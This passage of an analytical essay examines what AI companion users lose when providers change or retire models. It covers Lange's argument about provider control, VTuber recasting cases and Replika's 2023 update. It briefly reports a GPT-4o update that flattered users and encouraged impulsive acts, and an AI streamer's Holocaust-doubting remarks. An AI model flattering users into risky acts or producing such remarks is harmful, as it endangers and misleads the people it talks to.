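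Child-safety advocates praised the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). *"Death" of a Chatbot* calls it "much-needed" but also reports that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". These judgements are compatible, because a teenager can be better off without a companion in the long run and still suffer badly when it is taken away.

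Some users quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* accepted that minors needed protection but wanted a narrower rule. They asked platforms to block sexual material without also removing emotional and creative support, and to give users time to adjust. Such a rule would have preserved more relationships, but it wouldn't have addressed the worry about open-ended chat itself.

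Young people can also get around age limits. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) cites anecdotal evidence that they still get onto Character.AI, where signing up with a false age is easy. A girl who does this keeps her companion but presumably loses the protections meant for her age group.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step". But she also told Fortune that the company had not addressed how suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent might affect them psychologically. Jain also leads Tech Justice Law and is one of the lawyers suing OpenAI, so she is unlikely to want the chats to continue, but she objected to how the company was ending them.

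### When a provider may skip the notice

Cost doesn't justify skipping notice, because a provider can predict the expense of running a model for another month or two and budget for it. The risk of preserving a model's faults doesn't justify it either. That risk is a reason not to promise to run a model forever, but a month's notice doesn't require such a promise.

Urgent harm can justify changing or retiring a model without warning if the harm is serious and continuing and the provider can't reduce it enough while users prepare. Withdrawing the April update met this test, because the model was encouraging impulsive acts on a service with 500 million weekly users and a better version was ready. Warning people first would have prolonged the danger and helped them little, since few can have come to depend heavily on a personality that was three days old.

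A companion someone has used for two years is a harder case. The user has far more to lose from a sudden change, but may also be in more danger if nothing changes. Character.AI's approach of gradually lowering its daily time limit is one compromise, as it reduces exposure while leaving time for a goodbye. It isn't a full answer for a child already in crisis, because two hours a day may be too much and an abrupt ending may also be dangerous. Advance notice also gives minors time to open an account with a false age.

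Providers often change companions for safety reasons, and often without adequate warning. Do and colleagues attribute 15 of the 30 disruptions they studied to safety or regulatory compliance, and found that providers gave no adequate information before 20 of the 30. Five of the disruptions restricted what users could say to a companion or receive from it. All five were for safety or compliance, and none came with adequate warning. Providers gave adequate warning more often when they withdrew a companion, model or service altogether, doing so in five of eleven cases.

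These figures don't show how many of the changes were urgent. The safety category includes copyright claims and app-store rules, which may leave a provider little time but don't mean that anyone is in danger. The sample also leans towards badly handled changes, because the researchers generally included only changes that users had complained about or that cut off access completely.

The provider usually decides whether a danger is urgent, and it may be tempted to call a commercial decision a safety measure. It can act first and explain what it changed and why later the same day. This does not delay protection, and it gives users and regulators an account they can check.

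## The view that the fault lies in who controls the relationship

Benjamin Lange, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues that a company shouldn't lead people into what feels like a personal relationship with an AI companion while it keeps the power to rewrite that companion. He thinks this arrangement is wrong even before an update has hurt anyone. The company has the same power whether it gives three months' notice of a change or makes it overnight.

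### A triangle that looks like a pair

A companion relationship involves the user, the AI system and the provider, but the user meets only the AI. It appears as a single named character that remembers their past conversations and talks only to her. Philosophers, including Munn and Weijers, have mostly focused on the user and the AI and asked whether an AI has the qualities needed to be a friend, whereas Lange asks who controls the AI.

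Friends rely on certain norms. Showing concern for a friend involves some commitment, a person who hears a confidence is accountable for how she uses it, and someone who breaks trust can try to repair it. Lange argues that these norms presuppose three conditions. The hypothetical companion Mira, which went from teasing to polite when its provider swapped the model, meets none of them.

| Condition | What it requires | How Mira fails it |
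|---|---|---|
| Independence | Each party's contributions come from within the relationship, not from an outsider's specifications | Training and the provider's instructions produced her teasing, and new training produced her politeness |
| Non-control | No outsider can change at will how either party responds | The provider changed her manner, and neither she nor her user, Dana, could refuse |
| Non-substitutability | No outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally continues | A different model now answers under her name, with her memory file |

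Someone can be independent and still be influenced by others. A friend's upbringing shapes her sense of humour, but the humour is then hers, and she can keep it when someone tells her to stop. The memory file doesn't preserve non-substitutability either, because it keeps the record of the relationship but not the participant. When a doctor retires, her patients know that they are starting again with someone new, but Dana got no such signal.

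Mira failed the conditions even before the swap. They concern what an outsider can do, so a provider that never changes a model still has the control Lange objects to. He calls it *constitutive control*, the combined ability to set how the AI responds, to change this without its consent or resistance, and to end it. An employer or a therapist may influence someone heavily, but neither can do all three. Meeting the conditions doesn't make a relationship good, since two people who strongly dislike each other can easily meet them.

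### Unilateral relationship revision power

A provider has *unilateral relationship revision power* when it can change how the AI interacts with a user from outside the interaction, where the user can't hold the provider to account. Dana can ask Mira why she has become so polite, but the provider made that decision, and Mira's answer will come from the new model.

Lange compares this to Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian courts Roxane with words that Cyrano feeds him. Even if Roxane found out, she couldn't hold Christian to the words, because they were never his, and in speaking to Christian she wouldn't be speaking to Cyrano. So on Lange's view, telling users that a company controls their companion doesn't solve the problem.

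Lange thinks a provider does wrong when it has constitutive control over a product and also designs it so that people come to expect from it what they would expect of a friend, for instance through lasting memory, a warm character and gradually deepening intimacy. Constitutive control isn't wrong in itself. A novelist has it over her characters, and the maker of a calculator app can change or replace the app at will. Lange doesn't count the app maker's control as unilateral relationship revision power, because a calculator offers no personal relationship.

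He supports this with an imaginary financial firm. Its advisers win trust by following a company playbook of personalised scripts and regular follow-ups, and a client comes to tell her adviser about her fears and her family. The firm can't then say it never promised her anything. It designed the reliance, knew it would happen and profits from it, so it owes her some protection, whatever disclaimer she signed.

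Suppose the firm provides that protection. It treats clients fairly, gives notice of changes and keeps every contract, but still encourages clients to rely deeply and personally on advisers it may reassign at any time. Lange thinks the firm still does something wrong, because it leads clients to expect stability it can't guarantee. He draws on the philosophers Seana Shiffrin and David Owens, who argue that someone can damage the conditions under which people trust each other without breaking a promise.

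This second step is harder to accept. A client who knows that advisers move on, and who gets a proper handover when her adviser leaves, may have no remaining complaint. Without the second step, Lange's argument still supports duties to users, but they are close to the ones Munn and Weijers had already proposed.

### What the user loses

Lange describes three consequences. One is *normative hollowing*, in which the companion appears to make commitments that nobody in the conversation is obliged to keep. A user tells her companion about her divorce, and the next week it asks how she is coping. A friend who did that and then ignored her for a month would owe her an explanation. If an update ends the companion's check-ins, nobody in the conversation has broken a commitment, because nobody made one.

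*Displaced vulnerability* means that a user makes herself vulnerable in a conversation while someone outside it controls what happens to her. A friend who knows about your depression has usually confided in you too, and has to face you if she gossips. The provider has confided nothing and doesn't have to face the user. Doctors also have power over vulnerable people, but their patients are usually ill before they meet, whereas a companion company helps to create the vulnerability it then controls. Lange adds that a user who saves her logs and compares versions may look unhealthily dependent when she is responding sensibly to an insecure position.

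*Structural irreconcilability* means that nobody in the conversation can answer for a breach of trust. A friend who betrays a confidence could apologise, even if she refuses to. After Replika's 2023 update, some users tried to rebuild trust with companions that hadn't made the change. Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied did the repair themselves after an update, repeating code words and shared phrases to bring back the companion they knew. In Lange's view, even reversing an update wouldn't count as reconciliation, because it would be another product decision.

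That seems too strict. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users two days after removing it, which is what many of them wanted. Lange would say the company was responding to customers, not to a partner in a relationship, but a user who has her companion back may not care about the distinction. How much his point matters in practice depends on how well users can hold a provider to account outside the chat.

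### Complaining to the company

For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adults in November 2025, recruiting them through Reddit communities about AI companions. The participants had used companions for four months to five years, on services including Replika, Nomi.AI and ChatGPT. Eom and colleagues conclude that responsibility "runs inversely to control", in that platforms control whether a companion continues, while users deal with the consequences when it changes or fails.

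One participant's Nomi.AI companion spontaneously developed a sexual fetish. The participant tried fixes from Reddit for two or three weeks, then deleted the companion. The participant said that when people reported such problems on companion forums, the lead developer told them they must have prompted the behaviour, and critical posts disappeared. Another participant filed a disability-rights complaint against OpenAI after ChatGPT's safety system changed its tone in a way that felt "like a punishment". More than a month later, the company hadn't replied.

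Many participants understood the risks of dependence and flattery well and carried on anyway, so better warnings alone would probably not have protected them. They wanted some restrictions, but not a ban. One accepted intervention when a user is suicidal but opposed guardrails that would "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Another supported age limits but didn't want to give names and birth dates to a verification company.

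The interviewees are committed users from enthusiast communities. As Eom and colleagues acknowledge, such a sample tends to miss people who left after serious harm, and it lacks the companies' side of each dispute. The failures also have ordinary remedies, such as replying to users' complaints. The interviews therefore support Lange's call for outside checks better than they support his claim that the problem is structural.

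### What Lange asks of providers

Lange thinks companies shouldn't let a companion make commitments they won't keep. If it says "I'll always be here for you", the company should either honor the commitment this implies or design the companion not to say it. He calls this *commitment calibration*. It goes further than the warnings Munn and Weijers asked for, because it limits what a companion may say while the user is still becoming attached.

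He also wants to separate a company's commercial interests from its power to revise, much as financial regulation stops advisers from acting on conflicts of interest. His proposals include independent review of updates that affect established relationships, compulsory notice, and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. Finally, under *continuity assurance*, a provider that can't guarantee continuity must either stop implying it or offer substitutes. The substitutes are advance notice of personality changes with a period for opting out, a chat history the user can take with her, and help with the transition when a service ends.

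Lange says that these measures would reduce the problem without removing it. He calls such designs *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a serious reason against them, but other reasons can outweigh it. A companion that helps an isolated person through a terrible year might be justified overall, but its provider would still owe her these protections.

Lange would object even if the companion were unfailingly kind and the provider never released a bad update, because the provider could still rewrite the companion at any time. He takes no position on whether the AI has feelings. He thinks this objection is weaker for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, but that it applies when a company can foresee companion-like use and lets it continue. A customer-service bot is exempt because it doesn't invite lasting emotional investment.

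### The case against companions of any kind

Sparrow and Brown's objection would remain even if the provider gave up its power. Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* summarises their paper *Against Imaginary Friends* (2026), which argues that digital companions offer only an illusion of connection. They accuse companies of "designing to deceive" by marketing products as caring when they cannot feel. They argue that a lonely person who talks to a companion is still alone, and that governments can use companions to avoid real reform. They consider it disrespectful to design social robots for the care of older people, and Sparrow says each interaction with a robot means one fewer chance of human contact.

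Sparrow's claim holds only if a person would otherwise have visited. For a care-home resident who gets no visitors, the alternative to a robot may be no company at all. The claim is stronger as a warning about budgets, since a home that buys robots may hire fewer staff.

A guarantee that a companion will never change would satisfy Lange's demand for continuity, but on Sparrow and Brown's view it could make things worse by keeping someone attached to an illusion for longer.

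### Users know they are using a product

In Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, interviewees who turned to chatbots for company often began by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real. Many users also recognize the platform's role and blame the platform for changes. One user quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* complained of watching "as they tear my companion apart". Others lose sight of the platform's role. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants struggled to tell programmed changes of strategy from the chatbot "having an off day".

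Lange replies that the design produces the expectations, whatever the user believes about the AI. *Digital Companionship* (2025) partly supports him, as it found that knowing a companion was artificial didn't reduce people's emotional investment. But being invested in something is different from expecting it to last. Eom and colleagues interviewed someone who spent a stressful week trying to get a companion back after a model update and was always wary of losing it. Someone like that is attached without being misled about how secure the relationship is. When users know the relationship is insecure, much of the charge that the provider created false expectations can be answered, but they are just as exposed to the provider's decisions.

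### Outsiders shape human relationships too

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that some human relationships also involve a third party, such as a doctor's insurer or the parents who employ a nanny. Lange replies that parents can tell a nanny to be stricter at bedtime but can't rewrite her temperament. To get a different temperament, they have to hire a different person, and the child will notice. Earp and colleagues see a difference in motive. Caring parents who could no longer afford the nanny would prepare the child for her departure, whereas a provider has no intrinsic concern for keeping up a relationship with the user.

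The contrast is less sharp with Lange's financial adviser, who works from scripts and whom the firm can replace. She can still depart from the script, warn a client or resign, and a client would notice at once if the firm replaced her. A company could come closer to a provider's control by scripting everything a paid human companion says. Lange's reasoning would count against that too, so the wrong may not be unique to AI.

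### Some revisions help the user

When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it used the power Lange objects to, and users were better off. Lange can accept this, since a stronger reason can outweigh the one he gives, and he doesn't ask providers to stop revising their products. But compulsory notice and an opt-out period would have let the users most taken with the flattering version keep it, so his principles need an exception for emergencies, which he doesn't spell out.

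The objection also reveals a drawback of Lange's view. If users are safer when someone can correct the model, the provider shouldn't give up that power, and the only way to avoid the wrong entirely is to encourage less attachment. That might mean a shorter memory, a cooler manner and no declarations of love. His argument would then support building, from the start, the kind of companion that users complain about after an update. No user would lose a companion they loved, but some people who might have been helped by a warmer one would never have it.

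### A companion on the user's own machine

Lange exempts a companion that runs on the user's own computer if the user controls how it works, because then no one else can change it. Earp and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from commercial APIs, where the provider keeps nearly all the control, to models that people download and run themselves. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 people, two of whom ran local models, a choice the study links to worries about privacy.

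Many people who leave a platform become only partly independent of providers. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu from the months around the July 2026 rules. Some users rebuilt their companions through an API or on their own machines. Yuan and colleagues conclude that users' efforts to save their companions shifted their dependence among providers and technical systems but did not give them lasting control.

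An API user can keep the instructions and memories herself, but a company still runs the model and can retire it. Running a model locally takes equipment and skills that many people lack, and it can't restore a companion to its old form if the company never released the model's weights, as with GPT-4o.

Running a companion locally answers only part of the argument. If Dana had run Mira on her own computer from the start, no company could swap the model or change how Mira treats what Dana has told her. Dana would no longer be vulnerable to an outsider's decisions, and no outsider could commit a breach that Mira couldn't answer for. But Mira's independence would still be doubtful because a developer would have trained her habits, and nobody in the conversation would owe Dana the concern that Mira expressed. The commitment seems hollow less because of the provider's power than because there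 is nobody to hold it, which is closer to Sparrow and Brown's complaint than to Lange's.

Owning the system wouldn't necessarily make Dana less dependent on it. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* used an AI coding tool to build a substitute for a companion platform because they couldn't bear to wait for access to return. If Mira turned out to flatter Dana, only Dana could correct this, and she might not want to.

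## Do audiences follow the character or whoever is behind it? VTubers and virtual influencers

An agency can give a VTuber character a new performer in front of hundreds of thousands of subscribers, and changes in the subscriber count partly reflect their reaction. Few outsiders can see what happens when a provider changes a private companion such as Mira. If viewers are attached to the character, most should stay when a new performer plays it well, but if they are attached to the performer, they should gradually leave or follow her to her next avatar.

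Most of the record of real cases comes from fan databases and entertainment news, and in each case several things changed at once.

### Game Club Project

Game Club Project was a group of four VTubers who played the members of a high-school gaming club. It started in early 2018, gained nearly 100,000 subscribers within a month and peaked at over 450,000, according to Otapedia's *Game Club Project*.

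In April 2019 the voice actors walked out. The VTuber database Bacharu reports that production staff had mistreated and verbally abused them. Unlimited, the company that ran the group, apologised and promised a separate department to look after the actors. On 15 April the characters posted on Twitter that they were back.

Miria, one of the four characters, had a new voice in late June, and Haruto had one in early July. The company hadn't announced either change, and the channel lost more than 30,000 subscribers within a week. Planned collaborations with other VTubers fell through. On 17 July Unlimited apologised for the late announcement and said that the other two characters, Kaede and Ryo, would get new actors in early September. Viewers had about seven weeks' notice this time, but Otapedia describes a steady loss of subscribers until the channel went quiet in March 2020. The group posted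 its last video together in February 2021.

The channel lost 30,000 subscribers in a week, which is under 7 percent of its peak. The great majority stayed subscribed, though many people who stop watching a channel never unsubscribe. The slow decline that followed was much larger. Bacharu lists 258,000 subscribers for the now inactive channel, over 40 percent below its peak, and the first week accounts for only about a sixth of that loss. Some of those people would have left an inactive channel anyway. Both accounts are secondary, and they may have taken the 30,000 figure from the same source.

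Unlimited argued that the four had never been VTubers but were "CTubers", or character YouTubers, which implied that they didn't depend on particular actors. This account is second-hand, from ailog's *The First Three Months*, part of a fan's record of another VTuber's appearances. *The First Three Months* also reports that the group's videos had more dislikes than likes, on average, until the end.

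The defence has some basis, since most of the group's videos were scripted sketches or game streams, and people who watch a cartoon for years generally accept that the studio may recast a voice. But the company offered it after the replacements, too late to affect what viewers expected. It also fits badly with events in April, when the company reached an agreement with the actors and the characters then announced their own return. Viewers could reasonably conclude from this that the characters and their actors belonged together.

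Miria, whose voice changed first, was the only one of the four to continue after the group ended, on her own channel. A recast character can evidently survive, though it's unclear how much of the old audience followed her.

### Kizuna AI

Kizuna AI debuted in late 2016 and is usually considered the first VTuber. She claims to be an artificial intelligence, but a voice actress, Nozomi Kasuga, performs her. Activ8, the company behind her, kept Kasuga's identity secret until April 2020.

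In a video posted to her channel on 25 May 2019, Kizuna AI asked whether viewers would believe that there were four of her. The new versions looked like the original but had different voices. A Chinese-speaking version with her own design joined them on 30 June. The original voice then appeared less often, and fans began to suspect that Activ8 was phasing out the actress behind it.

Morrissy reports in *Chinese Kizuna Ai Fans Revolt Amid Rumors* that Kizuna Ai's following on the Chinese video site Bilibili fell from just under a million to just over 900,000 in little more than a week. The new voices can't explain all of the loss. It began on 6 August, when two new videos showed the character with a facial expression borrowed from pornographic manga, which fans called disrespectful. Bilibili's moderation also hid comments naming Activ8 from other users, so unfollowing was one of the few protests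 that anyone could see.

Activ8's chief executive, Takeshi Osaka (大坂), replied in an open letter, *致Kizuna AI粉丝们的一封信*. He said the company had featured the new voices so that fans would get to know them, while the original concentrated on music, and that it had no plans to end her activities. He also offered a theory of the character based on the Japanese idea of *bunjin*, that a person has no single true self. Someone can be one self with children and another on formal occasions, and both are real. On this view, the Chinese-speaking Kizuna AI might be the self that emerged from her wish to talk to Chinese fans in their own language.

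The theory works for one person who behaves differently in different company, but it doesn't easily extend to several actresses sharing a character. A teacher who is gentle with pupils and stiff with inspectors remembers both meetings, whereas the new performers had no memory of making the videos that fans remembered, because someone else had made them. In the terms of *This Is So Claude!*, Osaka offered character continuity (the same character) to fans who were worried about bearer continuity (the same performer behind it).

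ailog argues that the fear of replacement was mistaken but understandable. Game Club Project had just replaced its actors. For three months, every upload with the original voice looked as if staff had recorded it before the end of June. Some readers even took Osaka's account of what the company had been doing over the summer as the announcement of a permanent arrangement. The original returned in a livestream on the day of the letter, and from October she appeared regularly again, though less often than before.

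Activ8 later gave in to the fans who cared about the performer. In April 2020 it moved Kizuna AI to a new company, named Kasuga as the character's voice and made her an adviser. Kasuga had opposed being named and appointed, but agreed in order to reassure fans amid a dispute about whether she was still there, according to ailog's *Hiatus Notes*, which summarises interviews she gave later. In May the two additional Japanese voices dropped the Kizuna AI identity and left the channel, partly because the rumour persisted. One of them, aipii, retired that August after her team decided it was too difficult to keep working together, as NeoTokyo 2099's *Kizuna Ai alter ego aiipii to graduate and cease activities* (2020) reports.

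ailog reports that Junji Matsuda, who originated Kizuna AI, imagined her existing beyond any actor, and that Kasuga also wanted viewers to see the character as separate from herself. A large part of the audience, however, refused to separate the two.

### A voice that apparently hadn't changed

In January 2021, Kizuna AI was still getting comments about the supposed replacement of her voice actor. Morrissy's *Kizuna Ai Insists Her Voice Actor Was Never Changed in Recent Video* describes her comically furious response. She told viewers that there was no one behind her and that her voice had never changed, then re-enacted her first video with what Morrissy calls "pitch-perfect accuracy".

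The speech alone was weak evidence. The claim that nobody was behind her was part of the act, and the company had named Kasuga nine months earlier. Viewers had no obvious way to tell which of the two claims was a joke. The re-enactment was better evidence because anyone could play the two videos side by side. She also admitted that she had become more excitable since the early days, and asked whether viewers didn't change too. So a persona can drift while the same person performs it, much as ChatGPT users have reported personality drift within one model version.

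The belief persisted even in the press, with Otaku USA Magazine reporting that the character's original actress was no longer in the role. Her public appointment and her regular return in late 2019 are both evidence against this.

Viewers could also miss a real change of voice. In a forum thread where Engineering Nerd (2019) also posted, another viewer described gradually losing interest in the videos "without quite knowing why". The videos no longer seemed funny, and the viewer realised only later that the voices were different.

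One forum post is an anecdote, but it shows how a character can lose viewers who have no opinion on performers' rights and have heard no rumour, because a recasting removed the particular comic delivery they came for. The complaints of 2021 suggest that a rumour can also cause trouble when the performance is intact. Follower counts don't distinguish between the two kinds of reaction.

In February 2022 Kizuna AI gave a final concert before an indefinite break. Her staff introduced #KZN, a singing character with a synthetic voice, to support fans and creators "while she is asleep", according to Anime News Network (2022). Unlike the voices of 2019, #KZN had its own name, so fans didn't have to accept it as the original. Kizuna AI returned in February 2025 to focus on music, according to her agency, Asobisystem. She had made her name with comedy and games, so comparing her audience before and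 after the break would be a poor measure of loyalty to the character, because some viewers won't want music.

### Neuro-sama

Neuro-sama is an animated girl whose words are written by a language model and spoken by a synthetic voice, so she has no human performer who could leave. Her creator, a developer known as Vedal, often appears beside her as a turtle. She debuted in December 2022, and by November 2025 she ranked eighth for peak subscriptions in the history of the streaming site Twitch, according to *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (Hu and Freeman, 2026).

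Vedal has repeatedly upgraded Neuro-sama's model, voice and avatar. He reportedly held back one new voice after viewers objected, but neither of the two studies of her audience covers the episode. If changing the model behind a character were enough to drive viewers away, these upgrades should have driven hers away.

The larger study of her fans, *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 334 of them, interviewed 12 and compared about 20 hours of her chat logs with similar amounts from two human VTubers. In the survey, 83 percent said her actions reflected a coherent and distinctive personality. Nearly all were fond of her, and over half felt sad when she had technical trouble. Most understood what she was, since 72 percent called her a technical project by excellent developers. About as many also called her a virtual friend or an "electronic daughter".

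Ye and colleagues conclude that consistency matters to these fans in the way humanness matters to other fandoms. Viewers of a human VTuber may wonder whether they are hearing the character or the performer, and a slip out of character reveals the difference. On this account, Neuro-sama seems authentic because there is no performer behind the character who could slip. One interviewee praised a role-play that "never breaks character".

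That explains well why people like her now, but it provides little evidence about how they respond to upgrades. Fans can find her personality coherent without finding it the same as last year's, and the survey asked them only once. Ye and colleagues recruited through fan groups and personal contacts, and offered official plush toys as prizes. More than three-quarters of the respondents watched at least three times a week. The survey was therefore unlikely to include anyone who had stopped watching because they disliked an upgrade.

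When fans talk about Neuro-sama's consistency, they probably mean that her surprises are recognisably hers, since over 90 percent of respondents found her more unpredictable than human VTubers. One interviewee said that "the core Neuro-sama is still there", while a longtime viewer described many small upgrades to her intelligence, personality and voice that together made her growth obvious.

Ye and colleagues go too far when they treat the absence of a performer as a guarantee of stability. Neuro-sama can't be disrupted by a performer's bad day or resignation, but she can still be changed by a model swap. Their own advice to developers includes long-term memory to prevent drift and guardrails to keep the persona in character, which implies that somebody has to maintain her consistency.

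Neuro-sama's fans follow Vedal as well as the character. Among those who had paid money, 81 percent said they did so to show affection for Neuro-sama and 77 percent to support Vedal and his work. One fan traced the bond to streams in which Vedal discussed what she was and she argued that her emotions were real. Neuro-sama's success through many upgrades is therefore weak evidence that audiences don't care who or what is behind a character, because Vedal, the part they can see, has stayed the same throughout.

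Viewers also help shape the AI VTuber's stream. About a quarter of her chat messages were questions or commands, the largest category, whereas general reactions dominated the human VTubers' chats. About 85 percent of her paid messages were attempts to steer the stream. Viewers who like provoking new behaviour may enjoy an upgrade because it gives them new responses to explore, while a companion user who wants the same reassurance every night has less reason to enjoy it.

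### Growing up, or a lobotomy

Hu and Freeman collected unsolicited viewer comments on 331 videos from a fan-run YouTube channel of Neuro-sama clips, posted between January 2023 and April 2025. After dropping comments of ten words or fewer, they sampled 1,891, taking proportionally more from videos with few comments so that popular videos wouldn't dominate the sample. About a tenth of the sampled comments were irrelevant.

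About 11 percent of the comments described her as growing psychologically. "It's like watching an actual human growing up," one viewer wrote. Another said that she now talked like a sulky teenager instead of an "aloof innocent bratty girl". A user who noticed the same change of personality in an AI partner might well say that the partner had been replaced.

The parent-and-child story probably helps viewers accept changes in Neuro-sama. They often describe Vedal as a tired father and Neuro-sama as his rebellious daughter. People expect a daughter to talk differently at fifteen than at seven, but they don't expect a husband or best friend to change that quickly. The story also leads viewers to see technical faults as traits. They found a lag "kind of cute" and read a mistimed blush as embarrassment.

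This tolerance had limits. One commenter warned that big changes by Vedal might destroy the personalities of Neuro-sama and her AI "sister", Evil, "like a lobotomy". Users of ChatGPT companions also used that word. The commenter was predicting a reaction, so the comment doesn't show what the audience would do, but it shows that some fans distinguish small improvements from a change that would end the character.

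The fear arose in a discussion of safety. Twitch had temporarily banned Neuro-sama in early 2023 after she made remarks doubting the Holocaust, and some commenters blamed her training data for such behaviour. Thorough retraining might fix the problem but also lose the character. Hu and Freeman suggest improving her ethics gradually and presenting the changes as events in her life, such as a lecture from Vedal on stream.

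That suits a public show whose viewers know there is a developer and can watch him work. The same device would be troubling in a companion app. If the provider changed the model and a user heard that her companion had "learned from his mistakes", she would be getting a fictional reason for the change instead of the real one.

Hu and Freeman's sample, like the survey's, probably consists largely of enthusiasts, since it draws on people who comment at length on a fan channel's favourite clips. Neither study compared an audience before and after a particular upgrade. Together they show that an attached audience can describe changes as growth, but not how many viewers each change drove away.

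### Virtual influencers

Followers of virtual influencers often can't see who writes the posts. Hu and Freeman cite earlier research in which social media users suspected that an AI influencer was hiding its creator's intentions and manipulating its audience. Influencers that claimed personal experiences could also seem deceitful. Hu and Freeman think Vedal avoids some of this distrust by appearing alongside his creation. That's a plausible reading of the comments, but they didn't measure trust or compare his AI streamer with a similar one whose developer stayed hidden.

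Dapper Labs, a blockchain company, bought Brud, the company behind the virtual influencer Lil Miquela, in 2021. A sale like this is close to the reverse of a recasting, because the character gets a new owner but the same writers and artists can go on making her posts. A follower who doesn't read business news may notice nothing. The sale would matter a good deal, though, to someone who had confided in her by private message, because a different company would now hold those messages.

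The influencer research that Hu and Freeman review mostly covers attitudes to posts and videos. It does not document how audiences respond when an influencer's owner or production method changes. A steady follower count after such a change would be hard to interpret, because followers might have accepted the change or never heard about it.

### Why the reactions differed

Game Club Project lost viewers after its characters changed, while Neuro-sama kept a devoted audience through repeated upgrades. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show that people care about human performers but not about which model runs an AI, and the GPT-4o protests suggest that some users do care about the model.

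| Case | Was a human performer displaced? | What the audience was told | Pace | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game Club Project, June–July 2019 | Yes, after complaints of abuse | Nothing until afterwards | Sudden | Public |
| Game Club Project, September 2019 | Yes | About seven weeks ahead | Sudden, with notice | Public |
| Kizuna AI, summer 2019 | She appeared less for some months | New voices announced; her absence poorly explained | Over months | Public |
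| Neuro-sama, since 2022 | No | The developer discusses her openly | Many small steps | Public |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | No | No advance warning | Sudden | Private |

Loyalty to mistreated actors explains much of what happened to Game Club Project. Bacharu reports that Unlimited's other channels also lost subscribers, which suggests that people were punishing the company as well as rejecting two new voices. The actors' walkout in April had also made the dispute public. Xu (2024), in *Boundary between Virtuality and Reality*, argues more generally that agencies' contracts break the fantasy and shift viewers' attention from the avatar to the performer. If so, agencies help create the loyalty to performers that makes them hard to replace.

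But concern for a mistreated actor can't be the whole explanation. The viewer who found Kizuna AI's videos less funny hadn't noticed any mistreatment, and GPT-4o had no actor for its users to defend.

Secrecy probably made things worse for Unlimited, since an unannounced replacement straight after a labour dispute looks like concealment. Activ8 ran into trouble too, although it was open about adding new voices. It introduced them in a cheerful video with a joke in the title, but told viewers too little about what would happen to the person they already liked.

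The effect of speed is harder to judge, because a human voice actress can't be replaced gradually. Software can change a little at a time, and Neuro-sama's viewers seem comfortable with that. But if each step is small enough to pass for growth, people may end up accepting a character they would have rejected at the start, and they could miss a change for the worse in the same way.

Private bonds could hurt more than public ones when they break. After a VTuber is recast, viewers still have one another and an archive of old videos, and few of them have lost a confidant, whereas a companion user may have told nobody else about the relationship. But public audiences can organise quickly and visibly lower a subscriber count, so the 2019 figures may reflect how easy it was to protest more than how much people suffered. The #keep4o campaign shows that people with private bonds can organise too,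 once they find each other.

### A comparison that could separate them

Agencies could learn why viewers leave after a recasting by studying cases in which nobody behaved badly. Suppose a performer retires happily, tells viewers so and introduces her successor. If the audience leaves at the same rate as Game Club Project's did, mistreatment and secrecy can't be the main causes. If nearly everyone stays, viewers care more about how the change happens than about who performs the character.

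Tracking regular viewers would measure the effect of a recasting better than subscriber totals would. A researcher could count how many of the old performer's regulars still watch three months later and compare that share with the share over the same period for similar characters who kept their performers. If 60 percent of regulars remained after a recasting and 85 percent remained on the comparison channels, the 25-point gap would be a reasonable first estimate of the share of regulars lost because of the recasting. Repeating this for sudden and well-announced changes would show how much advance notice narrows the gap, provided that agencies hadn't reserved notice for the changes they expected to go well.

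To answer the title question, researchers would also need to know how many of those regulars follow the departing performer to a new avatar. Those who watch only the old character are following the character, those who watch only the performer's new one are following the performer, and many will probably watch both. Kasuga now has her own VTuber persona, Non-chii, alongside Kizuna AI, so researchers could compare the two audiences, although Kizuna AI kept its original voice.

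One test for AI personas would change the developer and keep the model fixed. If Vedal sold Neuro-sama and left the stream, with her model, voice and memories unchanged, the loss of viewers would show how much of their attachment had been to him. The opposite test would keep Vedal on screen and switch Neuro-sama to a very different model overnight. Testing whether private bonds react differently would require a persona that streams to an audience and also chats privately with some of its members, with the model changing in both settings on the same day. Researchers would need to ask the private users about their distress as well as their viewing, because a person can be badly upset by a change and still watch the next stream.

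## When companion users decide it is no longer the same companion

After an update, many companion users conclude that the companion they knew has gone and that something else is answering under its name, although they can't point to a performer who left, as fans of a recast VTuber can. Researchers call this judgement *identity discontinuity*. The case they have studied most closely is Replika's in 2023, when the provider mainly changed what the companions would say.

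### Replika, February to March 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Replika's parent company, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Luka tightened age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a subscription feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted and sexted now replied "let's change the subject", according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024).

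About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Luka hadn't warned them about the change, and they didn't know why it had happened or how long it would last. Many wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Even people on the free version, who never had the feature, complained that their companions' personalities had changed.

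On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let everyone who had joined before 1 February go back to their original companion, with erotic roleplay restored. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and that the app remains banned there.

### How close users felt

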